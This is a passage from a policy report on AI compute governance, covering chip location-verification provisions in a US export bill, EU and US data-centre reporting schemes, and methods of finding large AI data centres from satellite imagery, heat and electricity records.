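- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips under its control;
- timed replies to trusted landmark servers.

The Commerce Department could vary the mechanism it asks for by region or company. For example, it could accept a signed statement from an American cloud company in Finland but demand timed replies from a small reseller in Malaysia.

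The successive versions gave Commerce more time and more discretion.

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Set up reports to BIS of failed checks | Required, 180 days | Required, 1 year | Optional, 1 year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

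Under the June text, Commerce would also have to report its plans to Congress within 210 days and propose rules within 270. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, exporters might not need a mechanism until the end of 2027. Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require stronger mechanisms, because it would have two years after its assessment to do so.

Making reports of failed checks optional is the most damaging change, because a location check is of little use to BIS if nobody has to tell it when a chip fails. The March version required the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text ties them to whatever Commerce recommends, so Commerce could weaken the rule by making weak recommendations. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, though it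 would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

Other provisions address fears about what the mechanisms might become. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also does not require companies to change the hardware to verify a chip's location. It allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an international treaty.

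The bill's prospects improved on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed. They had not released the final text by 4 December, so the June provisions may have changed. Faisal describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If that is accurate, Commerce could still comply without collecting a signal from any chip.

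### Objections from industry and China

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility first. The association, whose members include Nvidia, described the requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports his account that company representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in this version of events, but it fits well with Nvidia's later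 decision to require location checks for some customers. The H100 prototype also makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has publicly tried the method across hundreds of thousands of chips or against a determined opponent.

The industry's estimate of how long the work would take depends on what the law requires. Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. IAPS suggests a firmware update could take as little as six months. Since the June text doesn't require new hardware for location checks, its one-year deadline looks achievable.

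In the summer of 2025, after the bill appeared, Chinese officials raised a different objection by questioning whether Nvidia's chips were secure. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (a backdoor is a hidden way into a device), according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). In July 2026, Beijing also denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

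Locating a chip by timing its reply doesn't require a back door. The reply reveals which chip answered and roughly how far away it is, and nothing about the customer's data or model. But under an American law meant to monitor foreign customers, those customers have to trust the manufacturer's assurance that the firmware does nothing more. Some may therefore prefer Huawei chips, as far as Huawei's small output allows, even if their fear of a back door is technically unfounded.

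Tracking could also make American chips easier to buy. The June text calls for Commerce to consider looser export controls for chips that carry a security mechanism. A Malaysian data centre that now needs a licence might accept location checks in return for faster approval. The server company that spoke to Martin was ready to do so.

### Chips and uses that location checks miss

The first gap is older chips. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence can confirm a chip's identity only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the H100 and H200. The prototype suggests that this is a limit of Nvidia's product rather than of the H100 itself. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks a firmware update could in principle reach chips already abroad, though their owners would have to install it. The June text applies to exports, re-exports and transfers of chips, so it appears to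 leave out chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner.

A location check is also unlikely to find the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may already have taken to China, because their owners have no reason to let them respond. Huang now accepts that smuggling occurs, and told senators on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). If a chip stops responding, the authority knows that something has changed but not where the chip has gone. It can ask the last owner, if a register lists one, and send an inspector to the declared site.

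Foster wants to close this gap with a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. A smuggled chip that did not report its location might then be unusable. The proposal is much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia and Beijing both oppose, and a fault or a political dispute could shut down lawful data centres.

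A US law could cover any chip under American export control, including those made by Nvidia's American competitors, but each company would need its own way to confirm a chip's identity. Huawei's chips fall outside American control, so checks that rely on US export law could not find a developer that trained on them. For now, the small number of Huawei chips limits how much training could be hidden this way.

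Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or for what. Before the November rule, a Chinese company could lawfully rent Nvidia chips in Johor, and those chips would have passed the check. So would the chips of an American lab that trained there to avoid a safety rule at home, since the lab would have bought or rented them openly and would have no reason to misstate their location.

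A safety regulator could still use the numbers. If a record showed 100,000 H100s at one site, the regulator would know that the operator could exceed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and could ask what the operator was using the chips for. But the June text allows Commerce to keep such a record for export enforcement, and it excludes chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

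## What data centres must report

A government can also learn about large computing sites by requiring their operators to report on them. Most such reporting rules concern electricity and water. Few require operators to disclose how much AI computing power a site holds, and no data-centre reporting scheme now in force in the EU or the United States requires them to disclose who is training which model there. BIS does now receive monthly reports on American companies' chips in five countries, but it collects them to enforce export controls.

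### The EU database

The EU has the most detailed scheme. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* requires a yearly report from every data centre in the EU with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. 500 kW is enough for roughly 500 H100s, which would need about a year and a half to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Any site that could train a frontier model in a useful time is far above the reporting threshold.

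The operator must report the site's name, owner, municipality and opening date, and its installed power, floor area, energy and water use, waste heat and renewable energy. It must also report the capacity of its servers and storage, and how much data flows in and out. The form has no fields for the number or type of AI chips, the names of customers or the work the computers do.

Server capacity is the reported figure closest to what an AI regulator would want, but operators calculate it with a performance rating designed for ordinary processors. Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres, recommended separate entries for servers with graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, and said operators should have to name the performance measure they use. Unless operators name it, an official cannot convert the figure into H100-equivalents.

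Many operators would struggle to give better answers. In a colocation data centre, the operator provides space, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. The operator is supposed to collect the server figures from these tenants, which Uptime Institute calls unworkable. The regulation lets the operator use "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism", so it can complete the form without recording which tenant has which servers.

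The Commission sees every report, and each member state sees those from its own territory. Both must keep data on individual sites confidential. The public gets only national and EU totals and averages, such as the number of data centres in each size category and their combined energy use. The largest category starts at 10 MW, so a bank's 12 MW data centre is in the same category as a 500 MW AI campus.

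### How many operators complied

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by consultants led by EY, counted 770 data centres that reported in the first round, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. The reporting rate was 73% in Germany, which has its own efficiency law, and 50% in France, but only 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. Six countries, including Czechia and Romania, supplied no usable reports.

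The compliance rate is uncertain because nobody knows how many data centres had to report. Of the 770 that reported, 608 were above 500 kW, but the estimated total of 2,199 includes sites of all sizes. The compliance rate would be 28% if all 2,199 were above the threshold, and 55% if only half were. The estimated total could also be too low, because it relies partly on an online directory that operators join voluntarily.

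Some of the reports were also wrong. The average site reported 17 MW of installed computing equipment, but that equipment used an average of only 15.5 gigawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant draw of less than 2 MW. Few companies would leave nine-tenths of their equipment idle. The median figures imply a more plausible 48%, so a few operators probably entered numbers in the wrong unit or left some out. The Commission considers only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026).

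The second round, in 2025, had similar trouble. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes it as compromised by confidentiality concerns, and says many operators withheld some or all of the required data on those grounds. They seem to have risked little. The Green Web Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit that tracks the internet's environmental impact, wrote in *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for failing to report.

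In 2026 the Commission moved to publish some information about individual sites. On 21 September it presented rules for a sustainability label, subject to two months' scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Under the July draft, described in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), every data centre above 500 kW would get public grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency, starting in August 2027. The law firm Philip Lee says an earlier draft kept all other site data confidential.

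An AI regulator would learn almost nothing new from the label, although residents would learn more about a data centre's water use. Auditing the reported data and adding indicators of how well the computing equipment performs would be more useful, but the July draft leaves both to a review due by the end of 2028. The draft also exempts data centres that support defence and civil protection.

### American reporting since 2023

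The United States briefly had a reporting scheme designed for AI. President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to report any large computing cluster they acquired or built, including its location and total computing power. A cluster was covered if its chips were in a single data centre, were connected by very fast links and had a combined theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. Developers also had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These reports were to cover training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests.

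In September 2024 BIS proposed making this a quarterly duty. The draft rule applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, so a lab might still have had to report chips it put in Malaysia. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finished the rule, and the US government has not replaced the cluster reports.

Maksimov (2026) notes in *Information Is Power* that American data-centre operators face no standard requirement to report their electricity use. They tell the utility the maximum power they will need, and many large companies publish a single electricity total for the whole business. Amazon's total, for example, could include its warehouses and grocery shops. Of 13 major operators examined in 2024, only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware.

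The energy statistics agency, EIA, has tried to fill this gap before. In January 2024 it ordered bitcoin miners to report their electricity use, under an emergency approval that let it skip the usual public comment period. The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council sued, arguing that there was no emergency. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey on 23 February. Within about a week, EIA agreed to drop the survey and destroy any answers already received.

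The miners won on procedural grounds, so the case doesn't show that EIA lacks the power to demand such data. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a 1974 law that lets the agency require information from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

EIA has been more cautious since. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area, where it had identified 196 companies that operate data centres (EIA, 2026). Each company needed to describe only one site. The agency told senators it planned a mandatory survey afterwards, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

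The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a survey of data centre energy use on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the new Form EIA-872 would go to about 1,400 data centres with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The notice doesn't specify whether they would have to respond. EIA estimates the total cost to respondents at $1.16 million a year, or about $830 per site. Comments on the proposal are open until 26 January 2027.

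EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law also stops an agency from using identifiable answers for anything except statistics, so neither a safety regulator nor BIS could use the survey to find a particular data centre.

Grid operators have a more practical reason to identify individual sites, because a sudden change in a large data centre's demand can destabilise the network. In July, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, proposed a register of large users whose power it could reduce during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The federal energy regulator has since approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to the register, according to 商傳媒 (2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*). 商傳媒 also reports that Congress passed an act on 1 December requiring EIA to include computing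 sites in Form 861, an existing survey of utilities.

State rules also concentrate on the grid. A 2025 Texas law requires any customer seeking a connection of 75 MW or more to tell the utility about on-site backup generators and about similar requests it has made elsewhere in the state. Texas also requires large cryptocurrency mines to register with its utility commission. California's SB 53 requires reports about AI, but from developers rather than data centres.

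Two recent bills in Congress would go further on energy. One would make the EIA publish information on existing and planned data centres, including who owns them, with fines of up to $1 million a day for incomplete or misleading reports (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, 2026). The other would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint each year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

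### Singapore's approval process

Singapore gets information from operators before they build. It largely stopped approving data centres in 2019, then reopened the market in 2022 with a competition for a limited amount of new capacity. Applicants had to meet an efficiency standard and explain what their project would contribute to the economy. In July 2023 the government awarded about 80 MW in total to four of more than 20 proposals. One of the four came from a consortium of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the data-centre company AirTrunk. A second competition, for at least 200 MW, opened in December 2025.

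This gives officials much more leverage than an annual form does. They can ask who will use the site as well as who will own it, and an applicant that won't answer gets no capacity. But the competition allocates scarce land and electricity, and it doesn't require the winners to report the models they later train. A developer that finds the questions intrusive can build in Johor instead.

### What each scheme would disclose about a 50 MW site

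Suppose a cloud company builds a 50 MW data centre and rents all of it to one AI lab. With 50,000 H100s, the lab could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The table compares what officials would learn about the site under each scheme.

| Scheme | Status | Information about the site | Names the lab? | Describes its training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | In force | Owner, operator, municipality, power, energy, water, server rating | No | No |
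| EU label | Planned for 2027 | Grades for energy and water efficiency | No | No |
| PJM register | Approved | A customer using 50 MW | No | No |
| Form EIA-872 | Proposed | Energy use and features of the building | Questions not published | Questions not published |
| Texas connection law | In force | None, since the site is below 75 MW | No | No |
| Singapore's competition | Used since 2022 | Operator, power, efficiency, economic case | Possibly | No |
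| 2023 US order | Revoked | Location and computing power, if above the cluster threshold | Yes, in the lab's own report | Yes, above 10^26 operations |

An official with access to the EU entry would know that there is a very large data centre in a particular municipality. A site drawing 50 MW all year would use 438 gigawatt-hours, enough for H100s to perform about 6 × 10^26 operations on the earlier assumptions. The entry would not show whether the building held H100s, newer chips that do more per watt, or ordinary web servers. It would name the cloud company but not the lab. If a developer such as Google ran its own site, the official would at least know the likely user.

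Even the 2023 order might have missed the cluster, because it set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second without specifying whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. 50,000 H100s reach only half the threshold on 16-bit numbers, but they are twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and reach it almost exactly. The lab would still have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations, wherever it rented the chips.

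Maksimov wants Congress to make operators report the electricity used for training separately from the electricity used for serving users. This would show that the 50 MW site was mainly a training site, which no scheme in force does. An official would still have to ask the cloud company who its customer was, and then ask the customer what it was training.

### What self-reporting can detect

A reporting duty makes an owner's silence an offence. Authorities still need another way to find unreported sites, but when they find one, they can punish the owner without first proving that anything dangerous happened inside. The duty also gives lawyers, lenders and suppliers a reason to ask whether the owner has filed.

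A missing report is stronger evidence of concealment when most honest operators report. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres, and the operators of two are hiding something and don't report. If 35% of the other 98 report, about 66 sites are unreported, and only 3% of those have something to hide. If 95% report, about seven are unreported, and the two make up 29% of them. An inspector could visit all seven in a month. The EU's first-round figures are much closer to the first case, so an unreported data centre there is hardly suspicious.

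The authority needs a list from another source to find data centres that have not reported. PJM's register and Form 861 are promising because utilities supply the information and have little reason to hide a customer they bill. Both sources would miss sites that generate all their own power, which satellite images and other open sources could help to find.

A false report can also be useful if an official can compare it with another record. The AI Act requires developers to document the compute and energy used in training. On the same H100 assumptions, training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 gigawatt-hours. If a developer reported doing such a run at a site whose operator reported only 30 gigawatt-hours for the year, at least one of the reports would be wrong or incomplete. Electricity use far above what a site's known training runs explain is weaker evidence of undisclosed training,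 because the site may also serve customers.

The proposed fine of $1 million a day would exceed the roughly $750,000 that a day's delay costs a 50 MW project on the earlier estimate, so a company would rarely gain by withholding information once an authority had found the site. In the EU, an operator that fears publicity has so far had more reason to leave the form blank. An operator that moved its site from Ireland to Malaysia would no longer have to report to the EU.

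### Trade secrets and security

Operators object mainly that the data are commercially sensitive. A competitor that knew a site's installed power and energy use could estimate its capacity and costs, and a sudden increase might reveal a new customer. When the Commission consulted on its 2024 regulation, Microsoft and the industry association DigitalEurope asked it to keep data on individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner found that the article the two had proposed appears almost word for word in the final text. The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its plan.

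Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach the EU's transparency obligations, in particular those under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argues that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. Members of the European Parliament have since called the clause "unlawful", according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

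People close to the Commission say it fears that publishing each site's data would make operators stop reporting. Experience so far gives this fear little support, because many operators withheld data on confidentiality grounds even though the data was already confidential under the regulation. They may not have trusted that protection, but enforcement would probably raise the reporting rate more than further secrecy would.

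An AI regulator needs access to the data and permission to use it, but the data doesn't have to be public. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which holds the EU database, but the 2024 regulation doesn't say whether the office may use the entries to enforce the AI Act, and it doesn't give other countries access. Publishing the data still helps detection somewhat, because outside researchers can spot errors and missing sites that officials overlook.

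The security objection is stronger for some details than for others. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that such buildings can become military targets. Anyone planning an attack would want to know the backup arrangements for power and cooling, which operators must report on the EU form. Hiding a 50 MW building offers much less protection, since neighbours, builders and the utility all know it is there. A regulator could publish the owner, municipality and approximate size of each site and keep the engineering details confidential.

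## Finding data centres by power, heat and satellite images

A large data centre is hard to overlook even if its owner files no report. It takes about two years to build, draws as much electricity as a town and releases nearly all of that energy as heat. Researchers can see many of the signs in satellite images without permission from the owner or the host country. The signs are good evidence that a site exists and of its rough size, but much weaker evidence of what its computers are doing.

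### What a large site looks like from above

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so 100 MW of computing equipment gives off as much heat as 100,000 small electric heaters. Most of the cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise these and other features.

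| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Very large, flat, usually pale roof | Warehouses look similar, but have lorries and loading areas along their edges |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | Other large buildings have them too |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with many small fans | Hospitals and hotels use the same equipment |
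| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | They may cover less than the site's full demand |
| Substation | Grey lot with transformers and metal frames | It may serve a neighbour, or stand indoors in a hot country |
| Gas turbines | Large units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites get their power from a plant elsewhere |

These features are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, though counting the fans on a chiller requires pixels of about 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-metre pixels, enough to show cleared land and new buildings.

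A construction site is easier to follow than a finished data centre because large areas of ground change from month to month. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows the foundations still unfinished. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the steel was not close to complete until August, although it acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

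Images can also show whether an owner is following a permit. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15. Residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The permit concerned air pollution, but an inspector could check a limit on the size of a data centre in much the same way.

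### From cooling fans to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI has published the most detailed method for estimating compute from satellite images. It starts with company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. If these give only a town or county, researchers search images of the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land there and matched its buildings to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

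The researchers then look for documents. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application gives the number and capacity of the generators. Some applications also include building plans and the owner's name.

To estimate the power of the computing equipment, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling and measures the units. It has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then

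computing power in MW = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

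The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the server and the network, and multiplies the power needed per chip by about 1.74 in recent Nvidia systems. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt, a site with 100 MW of computing equipment holds about 57,000 chips. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's B200 roughly does, the site has about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

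Satellite images do not show which chips a data centre contains, so Epoch AI usually infers the chip model from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess can distort the estimate of computing capacity more than an error in the power estimate. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 has about 118,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW of computing equipment, while Huawei's site at Horinger has about 48,000.

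The power estimates are fairly accurate when Epoch AI can check them. In two cases it learned the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exact. In others it compared the model's results with another figure, such as one calculated from the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of these cases, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate. Overall, Epoch AI judges that 80% of its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

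Misidentified equipment causes the worst errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Comparing several independent sources helps to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

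This is accurate enough to identify sites that could train a frontier model. If Epoch AI estimates 100 MW and the true figure is 50 MW, the site could still exceed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about two months with H100s. The method is less useful for catching a moderate lie, because a declared figure of 75 MW for the same site would be within the normal range of error. The estimate is also for capacity rather than actual power use, which Epoch AI puts at 60–80% of capacity on average.

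### How much compute researchers have mapped

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a database that covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 the database covered 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate both the computing power at the listed sites and the world total.

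Epoch AI chooses which sites to study, so 46% is not the share of data centres that the method can detect. It favours the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and still covers the United States better than other countries. With more staff it could certainly find more. But it usually starts from an announcement, a news report or somebody else's list, and a developer that avoided publicity would leave fewer such leads. Epoch AI also warns that there are many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute.

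Less is known about data centres in countries that publish fewer documents. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, made for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. Several of the largest Chinese data-centre landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, so they don't publish the reports that listed companies give investors. If a developer moved from Ohio to a country that doesn't publish permits, researchers would lose some of their best evidence, though they could still photograph the site.

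### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much researchers can learn about a data centre in such a country. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images of the campus, which has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. They saw only a few cooling towers in the North zone, where one roof had no cooling equipment. They concluded that the North zone's buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips, because AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. Two buildings in the West zone and two in the South had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of computing.

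A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* looks for signs of activity and uses them to date each stage. One satellite image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" around them. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour.

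| Date | Evidence | Computing equipment in operation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First building finished, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building finished, fans turning, cars outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building finished, fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Fourth building finished; local government notice | 216 MW | 104,000 |
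| February 2028 (projected) | Fifth building under construction | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The table lists the four buildings at 216 MW, although they have cooling for 286 MW, because Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use. That figure comes from a published occupancy rate for the wider district, since satellite images can't show how full the racks are. Epoch AI also infers the chip models from estimates of what Huawei had sold four months before each building opened.

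These assumptions make the compute estimate much less certain than the power estimate. The 90% range for the three working buildings is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. But on the assumptions used earlier, the site could perform 10^26 operations in 80 days at the bottom of that range and in about three weeks at the top, so a regulator would conclude at either end that Horinger could train a model that needs that much compute.

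Huawei did not hide the site. Land clearing began after an official ceremony in October 2023, and the local government has announced later stages. So although the study is good evidence that researchers can measure a known data centre from outside, it does little to show that they would find a secret one. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two AI sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but they may have missed others.

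### Heat and steady electricity use

Thermal cameras add evidence about whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. They doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The mine uses 700 MW, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. An AI data centre using the same power would give off the same amount of heat.

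Electricity records have a similar weakness. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI training's hourly electricity demand is steady, like that of a large factory. Demand from a site that serves users is less even. A utility that searched its records for a constant 10 MW load would therefore find training sites, but could miss data centres that mainly answer questions from the public.

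A search for customers that use 10 MW day and night would also find smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and the bitcoin mines that American officials struggled to count. Even among data centres, 10 MW is not unusual. A 2023 estimate put the number above that size at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and its authors thought this was probably too low. A utility can easily see that a customer is using 10 MW, but it needs other evidence to tell what the power is for.

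During AI training, chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. This cycle usually repeats about once a second, so it disappears in hourly averages. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter at the site's power supply could detect it. In five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large run. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

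Those results come from simulated data, and the method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre. It detects a repeating cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar rhythm could set it off. In continuous use, a 1% false-alarm rate over 288 five-minute periods a day would produce about three alarms daily at a site that did no large training, so an inspector would have to look for repeated alarms. The main obstacle is that somebody has to install the meter at a site the authority already knows about, so the method could help to check a declared data centre but not to find an undeclared one.

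Instruments on the grid occasionally narrow the search to one site. Mughees and colleagues describe how Dominion Energy, an American utility, traced a persistent oscillation in northern Virginia to a single data-centre campus. The investigation found which existing customer was causing the electrical problem, but not what its computers were doing.

### Detection from 100,000 to 100 H100-equivalents

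Data centres become harder to find as they get smaller. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare methods for detecting data centres of four sizes, for use in international agreements that would limit AI development. The table shows their judgements for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Its training times use the earlier H100 assumptions.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Satellite images | Aerial images | Electricity records | Documents and informants |
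|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | Work | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Work | Work | Work partly | Work |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9½ months | Fail | Work partly | Work partly | Work partly |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | Fail | Fail | Fail | Work partly |

The sharp drop below 10 MW comes from the cooling equipment. Cooling towers and the largest chiller plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely need so much cooling. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

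Small data centres can be hard to tell from other buildings by their cooling equipment. At 1 MW, operators usually install air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the whole data centre fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images, but that doesn't help much if the equipment outside is the same as on the building next door. There are also more candidates to check at smaller sizes. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are above 100 kW, and millions of American businesses use about as much electricity as a 100 kW data centre.

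The main test behind the 10 MW figure used an image classifier, a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre. Joshua Clymer published the classifier in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. They do not give the total sample size, without which it is hard to estimate how often the classifier would miss sites above 10 MW. If there were only 20 such sites, a program that normally misses one in seven would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all. With 100 sites, a program that normally misses 3% would have about the same chance.

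Four misses are also a small sample. A program that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 H100-equivalent figure comes from a single study. They say it shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

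If satellite searches can miss data centres smaller than about 10 MW, they suit higher compute thresholds better than lower ones. A 5 MW site with H100s could reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP in about two months, and a search might well miss it. The same site would need about 19 months to reach California's 10^26. Because the size limit depends on electricity use, more efficient chips also allow more computing below it. By Epoch AI's formula, 10 MW of computing equipment with chips like the B200 already amounts to about 14,000 H100-equivalents.

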